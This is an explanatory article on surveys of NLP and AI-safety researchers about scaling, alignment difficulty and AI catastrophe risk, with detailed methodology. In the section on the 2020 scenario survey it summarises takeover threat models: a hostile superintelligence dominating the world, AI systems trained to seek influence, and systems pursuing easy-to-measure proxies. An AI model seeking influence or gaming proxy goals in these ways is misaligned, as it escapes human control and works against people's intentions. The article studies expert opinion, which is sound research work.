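# Surveys of alignment and NLP researchers on contested technical questions

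## What a survey of specialists can measure

In a survey of AI specialists, people who work in one branch of artificial intelligence report what they believe about questions their field has not settled. Since 2020, researchers have run a handful of these surveys among people who work on natural language processing (NLP), which is about getting computers to handle human language, and people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. The recurring questions are whether current methods will be enough if developers apply them on a larger scale, how hard alignment is, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

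### The three disputes

Scaling sufficiency is the claim that existing methods, given more computing power and data, are enough to reach a stated goal. The claim's meaning depends on the goal, which varies between surveys. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked whether scaled-up versions of established techniques would practically solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Other surveys ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only some of them define. Scaling sufficiency is easily confused with the weaker claim that scaling still brings improvement. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop bringing improvement, yet several leading figures expect it to fall short. One of them, Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, said at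 Davos in January 2026 that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

Researchers draw opposite conclusions about the difficulty of alignment from much the same record. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks alignment is much easier than expected. On this view, progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from the failures. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accepts that released models have misbehaved in ways researchers can study, but says that what has appeared so far is the easy version of the problem. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the failures of today's systems resemble those of more capable ones.

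Catastrophic risk covers outcomes of different severity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though surveys word the definition differently. Michael and colleagues set a lower threshold, a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and asked only whether AI decisions could plausibly cause one this century. A respondent could agree and still put the chance at 2 percent. Views on risk also depend on views about alignment. Pessimists doubt that people can learn to control a system smarter than they are. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that developers could first build trustworthy systems of roughly human ability, then set thousands of copies to work on the remaining research at high speed.

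### Whom to ask

NLP researchers are fairly easy to identify because they have a professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and a public archive of conference papers. Michael and colleagues could therefore define an NLP researcher as anyone with at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and count 6,323 such people. Alignment research has no equivalent register, so anyone surveying its researchers has to decide who counts as one. In 2025 it had hundreds of full-time researchers, spread across AI companies, non-profits and universities, and many of them publish on web forums as well as at conferences.

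Polling NLP and alignment researchers separately is useful because machine learning as a whole includes people who work on medical images or robot arms and may never have encountered the arguments about alignment. NLP researchers know language models in detail, and alignment researchers work on alignment itself. However, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*, warn that a poll of close specialists can leave very few participants and invite self-selection and echo chambers. Someone who thinks the alignment problem is trivial has little reason to make a career of it, so high concern among alignment researchers may reflect what they have learned or who chose to join the field.

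### From a population to a percentage

The target population is the group whose opinions a survey is meant to describe. The response rate is the share of people invited who answer. When surveyors advertise an open link, nobody can count the invitations, so the nearest substitute is the share of the target population that took part. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 327 members of the target population took part, or about 5 percent.

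A low response rate does not bias a survey if those who answer think like those who do not. When they differ, the resulting error is called non-response bias, and it is hard to detect because the opinions of those who did not answer are unknown. Vickers and colleagues found a possible sign of this bias. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9 percent, compared with 7 to 25 percent in four other surveys of scientists that they cite. Agreement was 95.2 percent halfway through the survey and 93.2 percent at the end, after a reminder, so the later respondents must have agreed at a rate of only about 89 percent. People who never replied may or may not differ even more.

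Most of the questions come in one of three forms. One is the Likert scale, which offers graded answers, usually from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Vickers and colleagues used five points with a neutral middle. Michael and colleagues used four points with no middle, to make respondents choose a side, but let them call a question ill-posed or say they knew too little to answer. The choice of scale affects the reported level of agreement, and so does the analysis. An analyst can drop neutral answers or count them as non-agreement, and can give "strongly agree" the same weight as "agree" or twice as much, so the same responses can produce different agreement scores.

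In a probability question, respondents give a number, such as the percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by a given date. Their answers distinguish people who think an outcome is barely possible from people who expect it. In a meta-question, respondents predict how their colleagues will answer. In the NLP survey, they did this by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20 percent agreement to 80–100 percent.

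Wording can matter more than any of this. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78 percent agreed with the COVID-19 statement. Vickers and colleagues surveyed the institution again some months later, using a Spanish sentence that referred to what scientific evidence shows and omitted the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". Of 143 respondents, 142 agreed.

### Why the average is not enough

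Suppose that two groups of ten researchers each give a probability, in percent, that AI will cause a catastrophe. The answers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 40, 45, 45, 50, 50, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60 | 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
| Median | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 5.5 | 42.1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 4 | 42 |
| Interquartile range | 10 | 80 |

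A report that gave only the mean or the median would make the two groups look alike. Everyone in Group A thinks the chance of a catastrophe is about even. Nobody in Group B thinks so, since half consider a catastrophe unlikely and half expect one. The last three rows measure spread, or how far apart the answers are. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, the mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the mean, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers.

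The mean and standard deviation don't show whether respondents are split into two camps. Ten answers spaced evenly from 5 to 95 average 50, with a standard deviation of about 29, but ten answers clustered around two opposing views can have the same mean and standard deviation. Readers need the whole distribution to tell the two cases apart.

### The PhilPapers surveys

The 2022 NLP survey took its design directly from earlier surveys of philosophers. In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 931 philosophers in 99 departments on 30 questions, such as whether God exists and whether the mind is physical. A parallel Metasurvey asked people to predict the results, and 727 did, according to PhilPapers, the philosophy database behind the project. In *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers concluded that philosophers hold "quite inaccurate beliefs"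 about what their colleagues think.

In autumn 2020, for the second round of their survey, Bourget and Chalmers emailed 7,685 philosophers up to three times each, and 1,785 (23 percent) responded (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Because they had a record of everyone they invited, they could compare the respondents with the people they invited. Metaphysics and epistemology specialists' share of respondents was about one and a half times their share of the population, and women's share was about three quarters of theirs. Correcting for specialty and gender moved relatively few results by more than three percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring, but the correction can only account for traits recorded in the database.

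The 2020 survey also shows what a fair comparison over time requires. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the 30 original questions unaltered and compared the old results only with those of 2020 respondents who worked in 100 departments comparable to the original 99. They also tracked the people who answered both times. In this group, most positions gained or lost less than two points relative to their rivals over eleven years. Changes across departments were sometimes larger and sometimes in the opposite direction, in large part because younger philosophers with different views had joined.

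### Signs that a dispute has closed

If specialists have settled a question, their answers should show all four of these signs: a large majority on one side, less spread when surveyors ask the same population again, no split between subgroups, and awareness among the specialists that they agree.

How large the majority must be is disputed. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposed that a claim is safe from later overthrow if at least 95 percent of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. Vickers argues that no claim that met this test has ever been overturned. The COVID-19 survey complicates any simple use of this threshold, because only 93.2 percent of respondents agreed with an elementary finding. Lack of expertise does not explain the shortfall, since 93.5 percent of physicists agreed. Some respondents may hold that nothing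 in science is beyond doubt, and others may have objected to the simplification or clicked carelessly.

Vickers and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on something uncontroversial and using that as a baseline for later results obtained by the same method, rather than setting a fixed score for consensus. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, likewise holds that no single number marks consensus and that the threshold depends on context. If consensus required 95 percent agreement, almost nothing in philosophy would be settled. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, the most popular answer to any of the 40 main questions drew 79.5 percent; it was that an external world exists and people can know about it. A baseline seems the better guide for AI surveys because their scales and wordings vary so much.

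Dellsén offers credence-consensus as a substitute for majority agreement, which is the wrong thing to look for on probability questions. Credence-consensus exists when a sufficiently high proportion of a group gives probabilities between *c* − ε and *c* + ε, for some number *c* and some reasonably small margin ε. With a margin of 10 points, all ten answers in Group A fall within such a band around 50, while no band of that width holds more than half of Group B. Convergence means that more of the same population comes to fit inside the band over time. A change in the average answer is not evidence of convergence, because a whole group can drift upward and stay as divided as before. A narrower spread in a later poll is not evidence either if the poll reached different people, and in a field that grows as quickly as alignment research, it may reach mostly newcomers.

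Subgroups matter because a large overall majority can hide an opposite majority within one of them. From the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll weighted toward the first three countries would have shown a solid majority for the wrong answer. A gap between groups can also come from the questionnaire, as it probably did at CONICET, so it is worth checking with a second survey before anyone bases a theory on it.

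Specialists can agree without knowing that they agree. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller sets out a simple account of group belief, in which a group believes something when most members believe it and it is common knowledge among them that most do. Without that common knowledge, members can keep arguing about a question after most of them agree. Michael and colleagues give the example of researchers who spend time defending a position as provocative when most of their readers already hold it. Miller also describes the reverse case, in which leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation in 1956 that hid serious differences over safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves. An anonymous survey could have revealed those differences.

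### Why a majority may be wrong

The best case for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 experts has a 60 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each expert's chance is only 40 percent, the majority will be wrong just as often. Trusting the majority therefore assumes that experts judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Both assumptions are doubtful for forecasts about AI. Specialists read the same papers and listen to the same prominent colleagues, and nobody has a record of correct predictions about systems more capable than people. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that agreement with some dissent is often stronger evidence than complete agreement, because complete agreement suggests that people have been copying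 one another.

According to Miller, we can infer knowledge from agreement only if the parties share standards of evidence, several different lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. Otherwise, a common bias may explain the agreement just as well. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, writes in a passage reproduced in Science Surf's *How to consensus* that scientific consensus comes from independent lines of inquiry that reach the same conclusion, not from polling colleagues. A questionnaire percentage provides none of that evidence.

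Bourget and Chalmers are cautious about their own figures for a similar reason. They do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. They think surveys are useful to future historians and for checking the claims philosophers make about what philosophers believe. *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2024) advises scientists against reporting the majority view when a field has no consensus, since doing so can obscure the reasons for the different positions.

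## Polls of existential-risk researchers in 2020 and 2021

Researchers who study existential risk from AI took part in two polls, in August 2020 and May 2021. The 2020 poll was mainly about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and the 2021 poll was about how likely one is. Both reached staff at four organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers tend to be unusually pessimistic; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then part of the University of Oxford; the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley; and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

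### Five routes to a catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, 56 percent of the 135 who were sent the questionnaire. Most of the 135 worked at a dozen or so leading organisations. Early writing about existential risk from AI had centred on a single hostile superintelligence. Critics had since proposed other scenarios, mostly in blog posts, and it was unclear which scenarios researchers found most plausible.

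Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. These are conditional probabilities, so someone who thinks a catastrophe almost impossible and someone who expects one could give identical answers. The organisers described five scenarios:

- "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and little of what people value survives.
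- Influence-seeking, from the second part of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all say over the future.
- Easy-to-measure goals, from the first part of the same essay: AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
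- War: people fight a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else.

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios, most of which had never appeared in public. The median respondent put a total of 50 percent on the first three scenarios, in which AI systems themselves go wrong.

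The mean probabilities were 15 to 18 percent for the five scenarios and 25 percent for "other". They were higher than the medians because a few people put most of their probability on one option. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent. Across the six options, the interquartile range was 15 to 31 points, which is wide for means of 25 percent or less.

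The organisers published only an abbreviated version of their results. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post based on the full paper, adds that respondents gave slightly more weight to the dangers closest to their own work, with people in government and policy emphasising war and misuse, and technical researchers emphasising AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The difference was about 10 percent versus 15 percent, too small to explain most of the disagreement.

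### Camps or loosely held opinions

To help readers judge whether the spread came from rival schools of thought or from many people guessing differently, Clarke and colleagues worked out what complete polarisation would look like. Suppose that respondents fall into six equal camps, each of which puts 100 percent on its own option and nothing on the rest. For any one option, a sixth of the answers are 100 and the others are 0, so the mean is 16.7. The believers are 83.3 points from that mean and everyone else is 16.7 points from it. The mean absolute deviation is therefore

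(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 percentage points.

At the opposite extreme, if every respondent divided their probability evenly among the six options, the deviation would be zero. The observed deviations ranged from 9 to 18 points, with 13 for "Superintelligence".

The comparison rules out six dogmatic camps but not milder ones. If each camp put 60 percent on its favourite and 8 percent on each of the others, the mean absolute deviation would be about 14 points, well within the observed range. Seventy-five people who each divided their probability differently could produce the same figure.

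Someone with no idea what to expect might give each option a probability of about 17 percent, but 96 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least one option, and 64 percent did so for at least three. Respondents therefore had definite opinions about what was unlikely, but little confidence in those opinions. When asked how certain they were, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die), the median respondent chose 2.

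If respondents were split into two large schools, one afraid of misaligned AI and the other of what people will do with AI, the split should also appear in the correlations between scenarios. People who rated "Superintelligence" highly would tend to rate influence-seeking highly and war low. Clarke told a reader who asked about this that the correlations were weak. They might have been stronger if the organisers had not told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. On balance, the evidence favours many loosely held individual views over a few entrenched camps. Outsiders cannot check this against the full distribution because the organisers promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw answers.

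Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This suggests a shift in opinion away from the original story, though it relies on respondents' memory of their earlier views, whereas the PhilPapers surveys compared answers that the same philosophers gave eleven years apart. Clarke and colleagues also point out that respondents may still find the scenario's premises plausible but think something else will probably happen first. The shift did not bring agreement on a replacement. *Solving the Right Problem*, a later review project by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, starts from the observation that the field still has no consolidated overview of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

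### Trouble with the definitions

The 2020 questionnaire defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A catastrophe counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the results pointed out that this included a nuclear war in 2050 that humanity could have prevented by building a well-aligned AI. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so. They guessed that few respondents had thought of these cases, but one respondent remembered being unsure whether they counted.

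In October 2021 Clarke wrote about these difficulties in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*. Before launch, the organisers had watched about ten testers fill in drafts while thinking aloud. The testers disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. The organisers would make a change for one tester, and the next would ask them to reverse it. The scenarios overlapped in the final version, and several respondents complained about this. Clarke worries most that people who interpret a vague concept differently are in effect answering different questions, and that the surveyors may average their answers without realising it.

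Clarke thinks more precise wording might not have solved the problem, because the field had no set of categories that most respondents would have accepted. Clarke recommends combining probability questions with open ones, or replacing the questionnaire with interviews, in which both sides can check what a question means. A commenter with experience of survey research objected that open questions tire people, and that those who give up may differ from those who finish. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts. Clarke also regrets that the team did not register its hypotheses and methods in advance. Analysts who choose their tests after seeing the data can favour their own conclusions, so this omission weakens the survey's interpretations more than its medians.

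### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran a much shorter poll from 3 to 26 May 2021. According to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), he sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at the four organisations above, OpenAI and DeepMind, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (about 38 percent) answered.

Both questions asked for the probability that the future's total value will be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

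- Question 1: "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research".
- Question 2: "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

According to a note, question 1 called for a comparison with an otherwise similar world that made an enormous research effort. Respondents could imagine ten thousand of the best researchers, emulated on computers, working on safety for 200 years of subjective time before anyone builds AGI. The questionnaire did not define AGI. Someone who thinks AI systems might go wrong even after all that work should give a higher answer to question 2 than to question 1. The answer to question 1 could instead be higher if the extra research would also prevent disasters that have nothing to do with disobedient AI.

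The median answers were 20 percent for question 1 and 30 percent for question 2, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Answers to both questions ranged from about 2 to 98 percent. Bensinger published the anonymised answers. One respondent gave ranges instead of single numbers; the other 43 answered as follows.

| Probability | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 20 | 14 |
| 20–39% | 11 | 9 |
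| 40–59% | 3 | 8 |
| 60–79% | 4 | 6 |
| 80% or more | 5 | 6 |

Most answers to question 1 are low, but a minority range up to near certainty. Answers to question 2 are scattered across the whole scale, with no gap dividing optimists from pessimists. The two can be compared using Dellsén's idea of credence-consensus, in which most of a group falls within a narrow band. A band extending 10 points either side of its center holds at most 27 of the 43 answers to question 1 and 18 of the 43 to question 2. These researchers were further from agreeing on whether AI systems will do what people intend (question 2) than on how much extra research would help (question 1).

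### The same words, read differently

Respondents' comments show that some of this spread came from the wording. One person, who answered 20 percent to both questions, could not tell whether "drastically less" covered only a ruined future or also a wonderful one that could have been even better. They chose a number between their answers for the two readings, and would have answered lower if only ruin counted.

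Another respondent gave 10 percent to question 1 and 50 percent to question 2. The 50 percent included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, since humanity might need such AI to come close to the best possible outcome. On the most plausible narrow reading of the question, the answer fell to about 15 percent. This 35-point difference between one person's readings of the same question is more than three times the gap between the two questions' medians.

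A third respondent noted that the people who deploy an AI system may want things that are bad for the world, in which case a system that ignored them might do good. This respondent gave 38 percent for question 2 as literally worded and 56 percent for what they thought it was meant to ask. Another respondent was unsure whether the imaginary researchers in question 1 would build the AI themselves or leave a blueprint that its builders might ignore. The respondent assumed a blueprint and answered 15 percent, but would otherwise have given roughly the same answer as for question 2, which was 30 percent.

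Many respondents also described their numbers as unstable. One wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move the answer by tens of percentage points. A reader of the LessWrong post announcing the poll said the clarifying note completely changed how they understood question 1, so respondents who skipped the note may have interpreted the question differently.

The ambiguity doesn't fully explain the spread of answers, because no alternative reading that anyone described would bring an answer of 2 percent close to one of 98 percent. One respondent, who answered 98 percent to question 1 and 96 percent to question 2, also considered a stricter reading of question 2 that excluded disasters caused by people who did not care what their systems did. The respondent still gave 85 percent under that reading.

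### Predictions that failed in both directions

Bensinger ran the poll partly to test a prediction. In 2017 Bensinger had written that at least 80 percent of AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved technical safety problems above 10 percent. Bensinger repeated the claim in a forum debate shortly before the poll, and Question 1 covered nearly the same ground. Of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named one of those employers, 11 (58 percent) gave an answer above 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about a third to four fifths. Among technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 did. Bensinger said the result was far below the prediction and attributed this at least partly to changes in the field since 2017, but conceded that the original claim was now in doubt.

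The published answers suggest that the forecast failed for a more mundane reason, the wording of its threshold. Five of the eight people who fell short had answered exactly 10 percent. If Bensinger had predicted "at least 10 percent" instead of "more than 10 percent", 16 of the 19 (84 percent) would have qualified, and the forecast would have succeeded. People tend to choose round numbers, so when the threshold is a round number, a small change in wording can greatly change the result.

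Readers guessed too low when Bensinger invited forecasts in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, a few days before releasing the results. One reader predicted a mean of 14 percent and a median of 6 percent on question 1, but the actual figures were 30 and 20. This reader correctly expected MIRI's staff to be far more worried than anyone else, but predicted a mean of 40 percent for MIRI and 7 percent for everyone else. The actual means were 70 percent for respondents from MIRI and about 19 percent for those who named another employer.

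A second reader guessed the mean answer at each organisation. All ten of the guesses that can be checked were too low.

| Employer | Respondents | Question 1: predicted | Question 1: actual | Question 2: predicted | Question 2: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| FHI | 10 | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| MIRI | 5 | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
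| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |

The reader attributed the error to their own relative optimism about the risk. Two forum volunteers are not a representative sample, and some of these averages rest on very few people. Still, Bensinger and the readers all followed the debate closely and made opposite errors about the same small group. Knowing what colleagues think is one sign that a field has settled a question, and these forecasts show little such knowledge.

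### Who answered, and who was asking

Bensinger himself noted two possible sources of bias in the poll. Respondents who knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high may have adjusted their answers to match his views, or MIRI staff may have been more likely than others to reply. MIRI employed 17 of the roughly 117 recipients (15 percent) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19 percent), so its staff were only slightly overrepresented in that group. Another 17 respondents named no employer, however, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI.

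Excluding the five known MIRI respondents from the published answers leaves the median for question 2 at 30 percent and lowers the mean from 40 percent to 35. The median for question 1 falls from 20 percent to 15. The MIRI respondents therefore raised the averages somewhat but do not account for the high level of concern.

Nobody can test the effect of anchoring in the same way. Some recipients had followed the forum debate in which Bensinger argued that most safety researchers put the risk above 10 percent, and may have used that figure as a starting point.

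Bensinger compared response rates among people who received the poll at different times. The rates were about 30 percent for the earliest group, 29 percent for the next and 28 percent for the last, so people with three weeks to answer were hardly more likely to do so than people with ten days. These rates do not show whether those who answered were more worried than those who did not. In the COVID-19 survey by Vickers and colleagues, agreement fell as late answers came in, which is a better clue to how respondents differ from non-respondents. Bensinger did notice that respondents with high estimates left many more comments, and could not explain why. If worried people were readier to write comments, they may also have been readier to reply.

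The number of recipients is a rough estimate. At OpenAI, the poll went to a chat channel with 85 members, with a request that only people who worked on long-term AI topics answer, and a colleague guessed how many members qualified. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer.

### Why the two polls disagree

The 2020 survey also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Astral Codex Ten reports a median of about 10 percent and a mean of 23 percent, with individual answers from 0.1 to 100 percent. Answers to Bensinger's question 2 had a median of 30 percent and a mean of 40 percent. The 2020 definition was broader because it included war and misuse, so its figures should have been higher.

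The mix of respondents accounts for part of the difference. Only 1 of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI. But in Bensinger's poll, even respondents who named an employer other than MIRI had a median answer of 26 percent on question 2. The 2020 survey also left out OpenAI, which his poll included, and covered several groups whose main concern was not advanced AI.

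The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger let respondents supply their own numbers, while the 2020 survey gave them a list that began at 0.0001 percent and had fourteen options below 10 percent but only two above 90. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. According to Clarke's account of the lessons learned, the organisers used a list because a survey specialist had told them that people reason poorly about very small probabilities and do better with one.

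No one has measured how much each of these differences contributed. Together with chance, they could produce a threefold gap between the medians of two overlapping groups polled nine months apart, even if no one changed their mind. Any comparison with a later poll, such as the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, has to allow for a gap of that size.

People who quote the results can easily leave out these cautions. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* (2023), Bensinger wrote that 91 percent of researchers on long-term AI topics at several organisations, including DeepMind, had given a double-digit probability on question 2. That is 39 of the 43 people who gave single numbers, and it includes answers of exactly 10 percent, which the failed forecast on question 1 did not. A reader objected that people who choose to work on long-term AI risk are a selected group, and that citing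 them without a caveat is like using the views of specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom believe in God, to show that most philosophers do. The comparison is fair if someone applies the figure to AI researchers in general. Bensinger said which researchers the figure described, but did not mention that more than 60 percent of those who received the poll had not answered it.

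## The 2022 survey of NLP researchers on scaling, understanding and catastrophe

The NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael and colleagues ran from May to June 2022, went to people working on language technology, such as machine translation or question answering, whereas most respondents to the 2020 and 2021 polls worked on the risks of AI. Its eleven organisers, from three American universities, asked for views on 32 disputed statements, on subjects ranging from anonymous peer review to global catastrophe. The survey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time of the survey, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were among the best-known language models.

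### How the organisers built the questionnaire

The organisers wanted questions that NLP researchers often discussed and openly disagreed about. They were especially interested in opinions whose holders seemed to think they were in the minority, or assumed that everyone agreed with them. They drew up a long list, voted on it and kept roughly the top 30. In February and March 2022, about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments tried out drafts and discussed them on group calls. Some of these groups worked more on AI ethics and others more on machine learning. The organisers asked the testers which statements seemed leading and what might make them quit the survey halfway.

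Respondents answered on a four-point scale ("agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree", "disagree") and were asked to pick a weak answer even if they leaned only slightly to one side. Those who could not lean either way could answer that they were insufficiently informed, that they preferred not to say, or that the question was ill-posed. The last option was for people who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing or thought the statement had no coherent meaning.

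Michael and colleagues exclude everyone who chose one of these alternatives from their percentages, and they count "agree" and "weakly agree" together. A result of 51 percent therefore means that 51 percent of those who took a side agreed at least weakly. The exclusions make little difference, because fewer than 20 percent of respondents opted out of any given statement, and fewer than 10 percent opted out of most. Combining strong and weak answers can matter more. For example, 30 percent of respondents expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak, but only 7 percent chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree".

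### Who answered

Anyone doing NLP research could take part, and 480 people completed the survey. The published results cover only the 327 who belonged to the target population of 6,323 recently published researchers.

The archive of the ACL, the field's professional body, lists authors' names but not their email addresses, so the organisers mostly relied on advertising. They wrote to the ACL's membership list, posted on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, and handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They also sent personal invitations to some of the 568 authors with eight or more recent papers, and promised to give $10 to charity for each respondent. *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, sent to the LINGUIST List mailing list, asked readers to share the survey and described it as "not the final word in any debate".

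Thirty-seven percent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Fifty-eight percent lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of ACL members, and 8 percent lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26 percent of members. Nearly three quarters worked or studied in universities. Sixty-seven percent were men and 25 percent were women, which is close to the ACL's figures.

### The main answers

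The table shortens the statements but keeps the wording that matters most.

| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| With the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP" | 17% |
| Representations of language structure "grounded in linguistic theory" will be necessary to solve some important problems | 50% |
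| "Expert-designed strong inductive biases" will be necessary to solve some important problems | 51% |
| With enough data and computing power, some model trained only on text "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense" | 51% |
| The same is true of some model that also learns from images, sensors or other sources | 67% |
| Understanding the possible development of AGI, with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers" | 58% |
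| Recent work on large-scale models has brought "significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% |
| Automation "could plausibly lead to" changes this century at least as great as the Industrial Revolution | 73% |
| It is "plausible" that AI decisions "could cause a catastrophe this century" at least as bad as "an all-out nuclear war" | 36% |

Respondents clearly favored one side only on the statement about scaling, which 83 percent rejected. They split almost exactly in half on linguistic structure, inductive biases and understanding in text-only models. They had predicted the even split on understanding but not the strong disagreement with the scaling statement.

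### Scaling and the Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for relying on scale comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have ended up beating methods that build in human knowledge. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, so they improve their systems by adding what people know about the task. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method and far more computation.

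Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

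Michael and colleagues treat their scaling statement as a strong version of the Bitter Lesson, and conclude from the 17 percent agreement that NLP researchers accept the lesson much less widely than they think. That conclusion goes too far, because the statement is about existing techniques. Sutton recommends methods that keep improving as computing power grows, but does not claim that researchers have already found all the methods they need. Someone who expects a new learning algorithm to master language without help from linguists agrees with Sutton but has to reject the statement.

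The statement on inductive biases is a better test of Sutton's view. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some generalisations over others before it has seen any data. Many image-recognition networks, for example, are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Every learning system has inductive biases, but Michael and colleagues asked only about strong ones that experts design. Their examples were universal grammar (the theory that people are born with principles common to all languages), symbolic systems (which apply explicit rules) and basic operations modelled on human thought. The related statement on linguistic structure covered representations such as diagrams of a sentence's syntax and graphs of its meaning.

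Half of the respondents did not think that expert-designed biases would be necessary, which fits Sutton's argument well. Since 83 percent denied that existing techniques are enough and only 51 percent thought that expert-designed biases are necessary, roughly a third or more must have rejected both positions. The figure is approximate because different people opted out of each statement. Those who rejected both presumably expect progress to come from new methods that do not depend on built-in expertise.

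The wording also made the scaling statement harder to agree with than statements supporting other approaches. Respondents had to disagree with it if they could think of one important problem that scaling would not solve, but they could agree that linguistic structure was necessary if they could think of one important problem that required it. The 17 percent who agreed with the scaling statement therefore held the most extreme view of scaling, and other answers show more support for moderate versions. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 27 percent chose larger hardware and datasets, the second most popular answer after new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks (33 percent) and ahead of better algorithms (19 percent). Yet 72 percent said the field focused too much on scaling. Respondents could consistently expect scaling to achieve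 a great deal and still think that it took attention away from other work.

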